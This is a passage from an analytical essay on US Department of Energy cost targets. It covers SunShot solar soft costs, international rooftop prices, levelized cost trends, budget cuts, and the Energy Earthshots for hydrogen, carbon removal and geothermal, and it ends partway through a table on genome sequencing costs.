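NREL (now NLR) counted 264 authorities adopting or piloting SolarAPP+ at the end of 2024, about 1.5% of the country's local jurisdictions. NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026) reports 37,393 permits that year, equivalent to about 7% of the rooftop and other small systems installed nationwide. Projects using the tool finished 12 business days sooner than others. Even in participating places, 57% of permits went through the old process.

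### How better panels reduce labor costs

Most of the department's permit programs were for rooftop systems, so they can't explain much of the fall in soft costs at large plants. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*. They distinguish soft costs from soft technology, which means the procedures, skills and working methods used to design and install a system. Soft costs can fall even if soft technology doesn't improve.

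Trancik, one of the study's researchers, set out the full cost equation in the 2020 report. The part for installation labor simplifies to:

Labor cost per watt = hours per panel × hourly wage ÷ watts per panel

Suppose installing each panel takes one hour of labor at $30 an hour. Labor then costs 15 cents per watt for a 200-watt panel and 7.5 cents per watt for a 400-watt panel. The better hardware halves this soft cost even though the crew works no faster and earns the same wage.

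Klemun and colleagues applied this approach to the cost of solar systems between 1980 and 2017. Improvements in soft technology caused only 10 to 15% of the total decline, according to MIT News. Panels had further to fall, since they cost about $29 per watt to make in 1980. The result also depends on how the researchers defined hardware. They included everything that happens in a panel factory, because the panel reaches the installer finished, so more efficient factory work doesn't count as an improvement in soft technology.

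A hardware improvement also tends to affect many parts of a solar installation's cost, while a faster permit affects little besides permitting. Hardware improvements also spread easily from place to place. An installer in Ohio can buy a better panel from a Chinese factory but still has to use the local permit application, even if a German town has a simpler one. MIT News reports that the countries with better soft technology 20 years earlier were still ahead, while those that had been behind had not improved much.

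So hardware research may have been one of the department's better tools for reducing soft costs, particularly if it made panels more efficient or easier to install.

### What do Germans and Australians pay?

Panels are sold worldwide, so large differences between countries in the price of home solar come mostly from other costs. In 2012, soft costs for a home system were $2.72 per watt higher in the US than in Germany, according to surveys of installers in both countries reported in PV Tech's *Residential PV installations in Germany cost less than in the US*. This difference was almost half the American price at the time.

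The gap is still large, though estimates of the American price vary widely.

| Home system | Price per watt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| U.S., bought with a loan, 2024 | $4.70 | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| U.S., 7 kilowatts | $4.00 | Permit Power |
| U.S., bought with cash, 2024 | $3.50 | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| U.S., online quotes, late 2025 | $2.49 | EnergySage |
| Germany, 7 kilowatts | $1.43 | Permit Power |
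| Australia, 7 kilowatts | $0.57 | Permit Power |

pv magazine's *Expiring US tax credit drives record solar demand in H2 2025* (2026) reports the lowest American figure, which comes from EnergySage, an online marketplace where customers can compare installers. Shoppers who compare quotes probably pay less than most buyers. Homeowners who bought a system used to be eligible for a 30% federal tax credit, but it ended for systems installed after December 2025.

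Permit Power, a nonprofit that campaigns for simpler permits, gives total prices of $28,000 in the United States, $10,000 in Germany and $4,000 in Australia. The sevenfold gap with Australia is probably too large, because Permit Power seems to be comparing a subsidized Australian price with an unsubsidized American one. IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research program, puts the average Australian price in 2024–2025 at $0.90 per watt after incentives. If those are Australian dollars, as seems likely, that is about 58 US cents, almost exactly Permit Power's figure. Permit Power also promotes an interview with a more plausible estimate, that the American price is nearly three times the Australian one.

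Subsidies explain only part of Australia's lead. IRENA's *Falling Costs Drive Strong Demand for Australia’s Residential Solar PV* reports that the cost of an Australian home system before subsidies, measured in U.S. dollars, fell by 67% between 2013 and 2020. A weaker Australian dollar explains some of that fall. American rooftop prices, falling at 5 to 7% a year, would have dropped by only 30 to 40% over the same period.

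SunShot's residential target of $1.50 per watt is about $2.15 in 2024 dollars. The typical German buyer pays well under that, and Australian buyers probably do too, even before subsidies.

### Too little power, or the wrong target?

One explanation for the slow progress is that the target was reasonable but the department lacked the power to meet it. The German and Australian prices are good evidence for this, because they show that home solar can cost less than SunShot's target with existing panels. The adoption of SolarAPP+ also supports this explanation. NREL offered the working software for free and even paid towns to use it, but most adopters came only after a state legislature acted.

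Authority over permits would not have been enough, however. The highest estimate of the savings from SolarAPP+ is 13%. Permit Power claims in its own report that streamlined permitting could cut costs by up to 61%, according to pv magazine's *Cutting solar permit delays could add 20 million US rooftop systems* (2025), but that looks optimistic. Tesla, which sells and installs home solar, has a lower estimate. It attributes 54 cents per watt of possible savings to regulatory reform, 57 cents to changes in how installers operate and 67 cents to hardware, according to Latitude Media's *Can the US bring solar installation to below $2 per watt*. Regulatory reform therefore accounts for less than a third of those savings.

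The other explanation, also partly right, is that a single price combined research problems with problems of law and business. If the price of home solar stayed high, the cause could be a failed experiment, a pay rise for electricians or an increase in loan fees, so the department couldn't tell from the price alone whether its research was working.

Leaving soft costs out of the target would have been worse, because a target for hardware prices alone would have excluded most of a homeowner's bill and the labor that a better panel saves. The department could have kept the full price as its goal and judged researchers on what they could control, such as the hours needed to install each panel. It would still have needed state and local governments to change the rules.

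Plug-in solar needed changes to both the equipment and the law. In 2012 the department imagined solar as a household appliance that would be easy to install and need no permit. Small panels that plug into an ordinary outlet now come close to this, but American states have had to change their laws to let people use them without a utility's approval. California became the tenth to do so in 2026, although its legislature added an end date to the exemption in language the utilities had sought (Warmke, 2026, *Solar News This Week*). The first bill in Congress to support plug-in solar followed in October (Casey, 2026, *Socket Full of Sunshine Act calls for first federal-level support*).

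## What became of the mission after it succeeded?

In November 2016, ten months before it declared its first solar target met, the U.S. Department of Energy announced new targets for 2030. They were 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for utility plants, 4 cents for commercial systems and 5 cents for homes, assuming average American sunshine and no subsidies. In the sunniest places, the utility target was equivalent to about 2 cents.

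Solar supplied 1% of American electricity in mid-2016, ten times its share in 2011, and had made up about a third of new generating capacity in the previous two years, according to the Department of Energy's *The SunShot Initiative’s 2030 Goal*. With its new goals, the department aimed to halve the cost of solar electricity between 2020 and 2030. As with the original 75% cut, it applied the same percentage to every market, which suggests that it chose the size of the cut first.

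The U.S. Department of Energy offered up to $65 million in research funding to support the new goals. Most of it was for improving panels and plants and bringing new products to market. Another $10 million was for improving the forecasts of sunshine and solar output that utilities use. Better forecasts help a grid run smoothly but do little to make a solar plant cheaper.

### A target in cents alone

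SunShot started with targets for both the price per watt and the price per kilowatt-hour. The 2030 goals used only the price per kilowatt-hour, or LCOE. A durable panel can cost more per watt and still produce cheaper electricity.

This gave the department several ways to reach 3 cents. It could fund research to make panels and installation cheaper, to make panels last longer or produce more electricity, or to reduce upkeep. Lenders might also charge less as they came to see solar as a safer investment.

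The next table uses the LCOE formula to show how much some of these routes would help. It gives the highest cost per watt at which a plant could still produce electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, assuming a capacity factor of 20% and excluding upkeep.

| Discount rate | 30-year life | 50-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0.65 | $0.73 |
| 5% | $0.81 | $0.96 |

A longer life and cheaper finance together would allow the plant to cost almost 50% more. Cheaper finance accounts for more of that increase than the extra 20 years, because at these rates electricity generated decades from now adds little to the total. The allowable cost also rises in proportion to output, so a plant that makes 10% more electricity can cost 10% more.

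A target in cents depends heavily on interest rates. A funder could meet it through cheap loans without any new technology, or miss it because loans became expensive.

### Why did solar need to get even cheaper?

At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a new solar plant could compete with other new power plants. But solar plants all generate at about the same time, so each new one adds electricity when solar power is already plentiful, which lowers the price they all receive.

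Wholesale markets generally pay every plant the offer price of the most expensive plant needed that hour. Suppose a region uses 1,000 megawatts at noon. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants can supply 600 megawatts at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, efficient gas plants 300 at 4 cents, and old gas plants 200 at 8 cents. Solar plants have no fuel to buy, so they run whenever the sun shines, and the other plants supply the rest.

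| Solar output at noon | Left for other plants | Noon price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts | 8 cents |
| 200 megawatts | 800 megawatts | 4 cents |
| 500 megawatts | 500 megawatts | 1 cent |

The first company to build solar in this region makes a profit if it generates power at 6 cents. Once the region has 200 megawatts of solar, the noon price is 4 cents, so a 6-cent plant loses money but a 3-cent plant doesn't. At 500 megawatts, even the 3-cent plant loses money. If the region still needs 1,000 megawatts after sunset, the price then is still 8 cents, but the panels generate no power at that hour.

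Economists call this the merit-order effect, according to Greentech Media's *Making Solar Too Cheap to Meter*. Most solar owners didn't notice it at first, because they had long-term contracts with utilities or received credit on their electricity bills at a set rate.

In April 2016, Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations and Shayle Kann of Greentech Media proposed in *Solar power needs a more ambitious cost target* that a complete solar plant should cost 25 cents per watt by 2050, a quarter of SunShot's target.

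In *Why Solar Will Need to Cost 25¢ Per Watt by 2050*, Sivaram and Kann based their target on earlier studies, which suggested that solar electricity would lose roughly 70% of its value by the time it supplied 30% of all electricity. If a plant that costs $1 per watt is competitive when solar is rare, it would have to cost about 30 cents per watt to stay competitive after that loss. They set the target slightly lower, at 25 cents.

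Batteries can move solar power to the evening, but Sivaram and Kann argued that this would only partly solve the problem, because a grid also needs to cover the difference between summer and winter. They cited a study of California in which storage 80% cheaper than expected reduced the loss of value by only about a third. By the same arithmetic, a solar plant could then cost up to about 53 cents per watt, still far below $1.

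They also doubted that silicon panels could become cheap enough, and wanted companies to invest in alternatives. Department staff had made a similar argument in 2010 and had been wrong about silicon. But 25 cents for a whole plant is much harder to reach than the 50 cents the staff had in mind for a panel, and Sivaram and Kann admitted it might be out of reach by 2050. They thought aiming for it would still help, because the industry's existing roadmap consisted mostly of forecasts based on what companies were already doing.

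Sivaram and Kann's estimate of the loss of value has held up well in California, where solar supplied about 30% of electricity in 2024. Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar*, estimated that a kilowatt-hour from a large solar plant there was worth 1.8 cents, 70% less than the 6.1 cents for power delivered evenly around the clock. The comparison isn't exact, since Sivaram and Kann were comparing solar with its own value when it was rare. On the grid of the central Plains, where solar supplied 1% of electricity, it was worth 81% more than round-the-clock power.

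### To the grid and back to cost

When the department declared the 6-cent target met in 2017, it said it would focus new solar research more on grid reliability and resilience, including energy storage. The falling value of solar power was a good reason for this shift. *Envisioning a low-cost solar future*, a modelling study funded by the solar office, found that solar could supply 13 to 18% of American electricity in 2030 if the department met its new goals, compared with 5% otherwise. Of the other conditions modelled, cheap storage most affected how much solar the country would build, ahead of gas prices and electricity demand.

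In March 2021, the Biden administration made cost the main focus again, moving the 3-cent goal for large plants up to 2025 and setting a goal of 2 cents for 2030. According to the Department of Energy's *Solar Energy Technologies Office Updated 2030 Goals for Utility-Scale Photovoltaics*, the country needed to install solar two to five times as fast to address climate change, and lower costs would encourage faster installation. In *The cost of solar energy production has plunged* (Physics Today, 2021), a department official said solar had to be cheap enough to offset the cost of the storage it would need.

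The other goals stayed the same. The table gives them in cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Market | Cost in 2021 | Goal for 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Commercial | 9.0 | – | 4 |
| Residential | 12.8 | – | 5 |
| Solar thermal | about 10 | – | 5 |

Large plants had to get about 10% cheaper every year to reach 3 cents by 2025, but cost reductions had slowed in the previous two years. Becca Jones-Albertus, the solar office's director, told Physics Today that the easy wins were over.

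The office again looked beyond ordinary silicon, awarding $40 million to 22 projects on perovskites, a family of crystals that manufacturers might be able to make into very cheap thin films. Silicon cells with a perovskite layer on top had reached 29% efficiency in the laboratory, compared with 26% for silicon alone. But perovskite cells lasted only months, and a solar plant needs panels that last decades.

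### What does solar cost now?

The industry missed the 3-cent goal for 2025 by a wide margin. Seel and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that the average unsubsidized cost of electricity from large American solar plants fell 82% between 2010 and 2022, then rose 25% by 2024. The financial firm Lazard later estimated a further rise of 18% in a year, as pv magazine reported in *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, says Lazard* (2026). Worldwide, the cost rose slightly in 2025 to 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures in PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*.

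| Unsubsidized large plants | Cents per kilowatt-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. average, completed in 2022 | 4.8 | Seel and colleagues |
| U.S. average, completed in 2024 | 6.0 | Seel and colleagues |
| U.S. range, 2025 | 3.8–7.8 | Lazard |
| U.S. range, 2026 | 4.0–9.8 | Lazard |
| World average, 2025 | 4.4 | IRENA |
| China, 2025 | 3.6 | IRENA |

Electricity from even the cheapest American plants in Lazard's range for 2025 cost more than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, as did electricity from the average plant in China. The original SunShot target still appears to have been met, because 6 cents in 2024 was worth only about 4.2 cents in 2010 money.

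Some buyers did pay about 3 cents. Seel and colleagues report that contracts for plants that opened in 2024 averaged 2.9 cents. But those plants received federal tax credits, and buyers typically sign such contracts two to four years before a plant opens.

Inflation explains little of the miss. Prices rose by about 15% between 2021 and 2024, which would raise a 3-cent goal to about 3.5 cents.

Higher interest rates raised the cost of solar electricity more. Seel and colleagues attributed the recent increase to more expensive finance, higher construction costs and slightly lower output. Construction costs rose only 1% in 2024, to $1.22 per watt, while the cost of electricity rose 13%, so finance and output probably explain most of that year's increase. For a plant built at that price, with a 35-year life and a capacity factor of 20%, electricity costs about 1 cent more per kilowatt-hour if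 investors require a 5% return instead of 3%.

But the plant would probably have missed the goal even with cheap finance. At a 3% return, building it costs 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Upkeep, which Seel and colleagues put at $25 per kilowatt a year, adds another 1.4 cents. To meet the goal on those terms, the plant would have to cost about 60 cents per watt, half the actual price.

The effect of tariffs is harder to measure. The research firm BloombergNEF found that the cost of a typical fixed-panel solar farm fell 21% worldwide in 2024, as manufacturers sold panels at or below cost, according to pv magazine's *LCOE of grid-scale solar expected to drop 2% globally in 2025* (2025). American plants got slightly more expensive that year. Tariffs and other trade barriers are a likely reason American buyers benefited so little, though labor and grid connections also cost more in the United States.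 Lazard also blamed tariffs for raising battery prices.

Solar was still one of the cheapest kinds of new power plant in 2026. Lazard put the cost of electricity from new gas plants that run for much of the day at 5.1 to 12.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The bigger problem for solar was the low value of its electricity. Seel and colleagues estimated that the average kilowatt-hour from a large solar plant was worth 3.2 cents in 2024, about half of what it cost to produce. Without subsidies, the average plant would have roughly broken even at a cost of 3 cents, while the average plant in California would have needed a cost below 2 cents.

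### Too mature to fund?

The second Trump administration requested no money for solar research in its 2026 budget. The Department of Energy argued that solar, wind and hydrogen had become mature enough to rely mainly on private investors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. Congress kept the solar program but cut its budget by 31%, to $220 million.

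The department had already moved most of the solar money elsewhere in 2025. Congress had expected it to follow the previous year's plan, which gave solar just under $320 million. The Department of Energy's *Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists only $41.9 million for solar in 2025. NREL and Berkeley Lab, the laboratories that measured progress toward the target, received only $3 million and $108,000 of it, respectively.

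The reorganization of November 2025 then folded the renewables office into the new Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation, along with offices for manufacturing, state energy programs and federal buildings. The new office's mission statement mentions batteries, magnets and hydropower but not solar. The same reorganization gave fusion its own office, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, although no company yet sells electricity from fusion.

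For 2027, the administration again requested nothing for solar, and the House Appropriations Committee agreed in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The department requested 63% less for the new office as a whole but more than four times as much for mining and mineral production, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*. By early December 2026, Congress had still not settled the budget and faced a December 11 funding deadline. Frank Maisano of the law firm Bracewell told Utility Dive that a president's budget is more about messaging than policy, and Congress had ignored much of the previous one.

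SunShot's success made these cuts easier to defend but probably didn't cause them. The administration made the same argument about hydrogen, which is far from mature, and the Federation of American Scientists noted that the department kept funding nuclear, coal and gas, which are older than solar. The department also changed its reasons in the 2027 request, writing of "rejecting federal subsidies that prop up intermittent energy sources", an objection that applies to solar power at any price.

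Calling solar mature also meant treating it as one technology. Large photovoltaic plants had met their target, but rooftop systems and solar thermal plants never had, and the same budget paid for research on all three.

### Stop, tighten the number or measure something else?

The department had a good case for ending research on making large solar plants cheaper after 2017. It had wanted solar to compete without subsidies, and companies now had customers and strong reasons to cut costs themselves. By 2024, large solar plants made up 54% of new generating capacity in the country. Public money might have achieved more on problems that companies neglected, such as cells decades from sale, or on rooftop costs. The department could have planned for this by stating in 2011 what would happen to each part of the program once its target was met.

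It might also have stopped work on technologies that were clearly uncompetitive, such as solar thermal power. Nobody had signed a contract for a new solar thermal plant in the United States since 2011, according to Seel and colleagues. In January 2025, the owner of Ivanpah, a large solar thermal plant in California, agreed with its customer to end their contract because cheaper power was available.

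Lowering the cost target was the easiest choice because the department already had a method and a series of cost estimates going back to 2010, which showed how far there was to go. The 3-cent goal for 2030 was ambitious but left 14 years to reach it. Moving the deadline up to 2025 left only four, when the solar office itself said that progress was getting harder. The department could have calculated LCOE at a fixed interest rate alongside the market rate, which would have made it easier to tell whether the technology was improving while loans became more expensive.

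A lower cost target also did not address when solar plants produce electricity. The most direct alternative is to measure net value, which is the value of a plant's electricity minus its cost. Seel and colleagues calculated that the average plant completed in 2023 produced electricity worth 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour less than it cost, even after tax credits. Results ranged from a loss of 3.4 cents in New York to a gain of 1.7 cents in the central Plains.

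Net value is closer to what the department ultimately wanted, but it would be a poor way to judge researchers because it can fall even when they do excellent work. Solar electricity lost a third of its value in 2024, partly because natural gas got cheaper and the summer had fewer heat waves.

A better option would have been a cost target for a solar plant with a battery large enough to supply the evening. In 2024, electricity from new plants with batteries cost an average of 8.7 cents without tax credits, including 3.6 cents for the battery. Such a target would have rewarded researchers for making solar power available when people need it. SunShot had set this kind of target for solar thermal power from the start, at 6 cents for a plant that could store heat and run after sunset.

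## Did cost targets work for other technologies?

In 2021 the U.S. Department of Energy began setting SunShot-style targets for other technologies. It called them the Energy Earthshots and announced eight by the end of 2023. *Energy Earthshots Overview* (Hogan 2021), a briefing for the energy secretary's advisers, listed the criteria for choosing them. An Earthshot had to tackle a difficult technical barrier, greatly reduce emissions, aim for a very ambitious result within a decade, and present an "inspirational challenge." The group that supported the program included a representative from SunShot.

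The table gives the eight targets from the Department of Energy's progress report *Charting the Path* (2025). They match those in the department's one-page summary, *Energy Earthshots are the frontiers of the clean energy transition* (2024). An asterisk marks a baseline calculated by dividing the target by the share of the cost that would remain if the target were met.

| Earthshot | Baseline | Target | Date |
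|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | About $5 per kilogram | $1 per kilogram | 2031 |
| Long-duration storage | About 50 cents per kilowatt-hour* (lithium-ion batteries, 2020) | 5 cents, for systems that deliver for 10 hours or more | 2030 |
| Carbon removal | None | Under $100 per net ton | 2031 |
| Enhanced geothermal | About $450 per megawatt-hour* | $45 per megawatt-hour | 2035 |
| Floating offshore wind | About $150 per megawatt-hour* (2022) | $45 per megawatt-hour | 2035 |
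| Industrial heat | Current emissions, which vary by process | 85% lower emissions at a competitive cost | 2035 |
| Clean fuels and products | Petroleum products in 2019 | 85% lower emissions at a competitive cost | 2035 |
| Affordable home energy | Typical packages of home upgrades | 50% lower upfront cost and 20% lower bills | 2033 |

Some of these targets are less definite than SunShot's. When inflation raised the estimated cost of floating wind, the Department of Energy kept the goal of a 70% cut but said the dollar figure would change. If a higher baseline also raises the target, a technology can get more expensive without getting further from its goal.

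### Hydrogen for a dollar

Refineries and fertilizer plants use large amounts of hydrogen, and most producers make it from natural gas. This process emits about 10 tons of carbon dioxide for every ton of hydrogen and costs $0.90 to $1.20 per kilogram, according to *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (Howe, O'Dell and colleagues, 2024). An electrolyzer makes hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, with almost no emissions if the electricity is clean. At $1 per kilogram, clean hydrogen would cost about the same as hydrogen made from natural gas. SunShot's target had a similar rationale, since it matched the wholesale price of electricity.

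The main costs of clean hydrogen are electricity, equipment and upkeep. An electrolyzer needs about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen, so electricity at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour uses up the entire dollar (Pivovar, 2024, *H2 Production Economics From Electrolysis*). If equipment and upkeep cost 34 cents, the remaining 66 cents can buy enough electricity only at 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour or less. Electricity from the average large American solar plant completed in 2024 cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour without subsidies, or $3 per kilogram of hydrogen.

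More efficient electrolyzers can't solve this problem, because splitting water takes at least 39 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of hydrogen. Even a perfect electrolyzer running on electricity alone would need electricity at about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. High-temperature electrolyzers replace some of the electricity with heat, but they need a source for that heat.

*Hydrogen Shot* (Hubert, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) explains how the department hoped to reach $1. The next table breaks down the paper's costs for one common type of electrolyzer, in 2020 dollars per kilogram. The electricity and upkeep figures are calculated from the paper's assumptions, and the third row is each total minus those two figures.

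| Part | 2024 technology, grid power at 7.4 cents | 2031 technology, wind and solar at 2.9 cents | 2031 technology, same power at 1.2 cents after a tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $4.26 | $1.39 | $0.57 |
| Upkeep | $0.54 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Equipment, financing and other costs | $1.85 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Total | $6.65 | $1.73 | $0.91 |

The 2031 columns are based on an assumed fall of almost 90% in the cost of an installed electrolyzer. Even then, hydrogen costs $1.73 per kilogram without the tax credit, so this route to $1 hydrogen depends on a subsidy, whereas SunShot's target excluded subsidies.

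Hubert and colleagues wrote that electricity would have to cost less than about 2 to 3 cents and be available more than 90% of the time. But their results suggest that even 2 cents is too much for most designs. With nuclear power at 1.8 cents, none of the three types of electrolyzer they modelled gets below $1.10. A high-temperature design reaches $1.00 with power at 2 cents, but only by operating flexibly and earning 10 cents per kilogram of hydrogen from selling its oxygen.

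Very cheap power also tends to be available for only part of the day, which leaves expensive equipment idle. In one of their 2031 cases, wind and solar power costs 1.2 cents, electrolyzer utilization is 74%, and the hydrogen costs $0.91. In another, power costs only 1 cent, but utilization is 40% and the hydrogen costs $1.03.

Estimated costs have risen since the department set the target. Howe and colleagues raised their estimate for hydrogen from electrolyzers from $3–6 per kilogram in March 2023 to $5–7 in December 2024. They attributed the increase to more expensive installation, electricity and financing, and to design changes that plants needed to qualify for a tax credit. Congress also set an interim target of $2 per kilogram by 2026, which the American industry has almost certainly missed.

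Hubert and colleagues measured progress in 2020 dollars to keep inflation from obscuring improvements in the technology. That measure is sensible for judging researchers, but a company deciding whether to build a plant has to pay current prices.

Hydrogen also had trouble finding customers. Many companies announced projects, but Howe and colleagues found that few had made a final decision to invest, partly because they had no buyers. The Department of Energy reported that electrolyzer installations had grown 25-fold since 2021, but its count included planned installations.

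Global production of low-emissions hydrogen grew 20% in 2025 to almost 1 million tons, less than 1% of all hydrogen produced, according to REGlobal. Investment rose 80% to $8 billion, Argus Media reported, even as companies cancelled many projects. China leads in making electrolyzers, and some manufacturers there sell them for less than they cost to make, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Much the same happened in the solar industry in 2011 and 2012, but cheap equipment helps hydrogen less. Even if the electrolyzer were free, the electricity would cost $4.26 per kilogram of hydrogen at the grid price in the table.

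### What happens if the hydrogen isn't clean?

The Hydrogen Shot needs a limit on emissions as well as a price target. Producers can make hydrogen from natural gas and capture much of the carbon dioxide, and the Department of Energy put the modelled cost of this method at about $1.60 per kilogram. That is much closer to the $1 target than the cost of hydrogen from electrolyzers, but the method's emissions typically exceeded the department's limit of 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of hydrogen.

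In December 2024, the U.S. Department of Energy e-mailed a press release that described the goal as $1 per kilogram for "clean-hydrogen production costs". The version on the department's website, *DOE Releases Assessment of Electrolysis Technology* (2024), omits the word "clean". So does the hydrogen target on the program's main page, *Energy Earthshots*, which the department updated in 2025.

Without the word "clean," the industry would essentially have met the target before the program began, because ordinary hydrogen from natural gas already cost about $1 a kilogram.

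### Carbon removal at $100 per ton

The Carbon Negative Shot covers six ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air, from machines that filter it out to planting trees and changing how farmers treat soil. The goal is to do this for less than $100 per net ton. "Net" means a project has to subtract the emissions it causes, such as those from the power plant that runs its machines.

The next table shows how much the rules matter for an imaginary soil project that spends $60,000 and stores 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Each row adds a rule to the ones above it.

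| Rule | Tons that count | Total cost | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything stored | 1,000 | $60,000 | $60 |
| Subtract 100 tons of the project's own emissions | 900 | $60,000 | $67 |
| Subtract 500 tons that escape within a century | 400 | $60,000 | $150 |
| Include $10,000 for monitoring | 400 | $70,000 | $175 |

The same project meets the target under the first two rules and misses it under the others. The Department of Energy chose a strict definition, in which the cost must include measuring and verifying the removal for at least 100 years. But it acknowledged that there was "no single standard" for doing this across such different methods. Measuring the carbon dioxide that a machine pumps underground is much easier than estimating how much a field will still hold in 2120.

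Solar power didn't have this problem, because a utility's meter shows whether the electricity arrived. A carbon removal buyer gets nothing they can see or use, so both buyer and seller can be satisfied with a project that doesn't work. A price target could make this worse by rewarding methods with cheap, lenient measurement.

The department had no reliable baseline either. It estimated that common designs for filtering carbon dioxide from the air would cost $300 to $700 per net ton at large scale, but it lacked enough data to estimate costs for five of the 11 designs it considered. Progress toward the $100 target is therefore hard to judge.

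### Drilling for heat in Utah

Most geothermal power plants need underground hot water. An enhanced geothermal system makes its own by pumping cold water down a well and through cracks in hot rock. A second well brings the heated water to the surface, where it drives a generator. Engineers usually have to create or widen the cracks, using methods from the oil and gas industry.

The target of $45 per megawatt-hour, or 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, came from a model of the American power grid. In a scenario with at least 90 gigawatts of enhanced geothermal power by 2050, the cost of electricity from the plants built by 2035 averaged $45.60 per megawatt-hour. The implied starting cost of about $450 was also an estimate, with very few plants to check it against. Some of the 90% fall could therefore come from replacing a pessimistic estimate with real data.

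The Department of Energy tests the technology at a site in Utah called FORGE. Drilling there sped up from about 14 feet per hour to 100, mostly thanks to drill bits and methods from the oil and gas industry. Drilling 10,000 feet would take 30 days at the old speed and about four at the new one. That doesn't include time spent changing bits or lining the well with steel, so the cost of a well falls by much less than the drilling time.

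In August 2024, the FORGE team pumped water through the rock for 30 days, mostly at 420 gallons per minute. The water came back at a steady 370°F (about 188°C), and the rock kept accepting water at the same rate. It was a good result, but a commercial plant has to run for decades without cooling the rock too much. The department then agreed to give the site another $80 million through 2028.

Fervo Energy, a Houston company, is building a commercial plant next to FORGE. In early 2024 it reported that the cost of drilling a well there had fallen from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over its first four horizontal wells. That September, it announced a 30-day test in which one production well brought up enough heat to generate more than 10 megawatts of electricity. In 2025 it drilled a well almost 16,000 feet deep in 16 days. It planned to begin supplying power from the site in 2026, with 100 megawatts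 in the first phase.

The company reported these results itself, and they cover wells rather than the cost of electricity. If wells make up half the cost of a plant, halving their cost reduces the total by only a quarter. Still, geothermal has made more convincing progress than hydrogen or carbon removal. The Department of Energy thought the industry might reach the $45 target early.

### Targets for emissions instead of cost

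The industrial heat and clean fuels targets require a technology to cut emissions by 85% and be "cost-competitive" or "cost-effective", but neither sets a maximum price.

This leaves out cost, which is often the hardest part. An electric furnace running on wind power can already cut a factory's emissions by more than 85%, but it is too expensive for many factories. SunShot, by contrast, set a price target for a fixed product, electricity.

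But a single price would have been hard to set, because factories use heat at very different temperatures and the American chemical industry makes more than 70,000 products. The department could instead have set prices for a few common products, such as steam at a particular temperature.

For clean fuels, the Department of Energy instead counted projects at each stage of development. It found 445 relevant investments worth more than $4 billion, and treated a growing number of pilot plants as a sign of future success. But a department can increase the number of pilot plants by spending more, even if none of the fuels gets cheaper.

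An emissions target also doesn't require a technology that can be produced at scale. Jet fuel made from used cooking oil can cut emissions by about 80%, close to the goal, but there is only enough used oil to meet a small part of jet fuel demand.

### Cancelled projects, surviving targets

In May 2025, the second Trump administration cancelled 24 awards worth $3.7 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Eighteen of them came from a program to reduce emissions from factories, which lost half its money. In October, the administration cancelled another 321 awards worth $7.56 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (2025).

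The October cuts included $2.2 billion for two hydrogen "hubs", or regional networks of hydrogen producers and customers, in California and the Pacific Northwest. Congress had provided $7 billion for such hubs in 2021. The other five hubs kept their awards at the time, but *What DOE cuts mean for 'clean' hydrogen* (Marshall, 2025) described their future as uncertain. *What Happened to Pennsylvania's Hydrogen Hubs?* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that the future of Pennsylvania's hydrogen projects was still uncertain a year later.

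The department said it had reviewed each award and found that the projects were not economically viable or didn't meet the country's energy needs. But the administration later acknowledged in court that it had cancelled $7.6 billion in grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state" (ABC News, *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics*, 2026). The 16 affected states had all voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 (Axios, *DOE ends billions in clean-energy awards after Vought post*). A judge blocked seven of the cancellations.

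SunShot's managers could also stop funding a project, but they did so at agreed points and using agreed criteria. The 2025 cancellations don't show whether the projects were on course to meet their targets. Most had barely begun. The Federation of American Scientists found that the department had paid out only about 1.5% of the money that the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 climate law provided for the cancelled awards.

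The Department of Energy didn't formally drop the Earthshot targets when the administration changed. In spring 2025, its website still listed the dollar figures for hydrogen, carbon removal, geothermal and floating wind. But targets do little without funding, and the department's reorganization eliminated many of the offices that had been helping companies build their first plants.

The cuts also can't explain why hydrogen had made so little progress, because its estimated cost rose while the money was still available. BloombergNEF wrote in a research note quoted by Marshall that losing the two hubs "makes little difference" to an industry already struggling in the region.

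### The $1,000 genome

The best-known cost target outside energy comes from the U.S. National Human Genome Research Institute. In 2004 it began funding university and company teams to cut the cost of sequencing a human genome (reading the roughly 3 billion letters of a person's DNA). It aimed for $100,000 per genome within five years and $1,000 within ten.

The institute tracked the cost at the sequencing centers it funded. These are approximate figures from its published series:

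| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million |
| 2004 | $20 million |
| Late 2007 | $7 million |
| Late 2009 | $70,000 |
| Early 2014 | $4,000 |
| Late 2015 | $1,200 |
| 2019 | $940 |
| 2022 | $500 |

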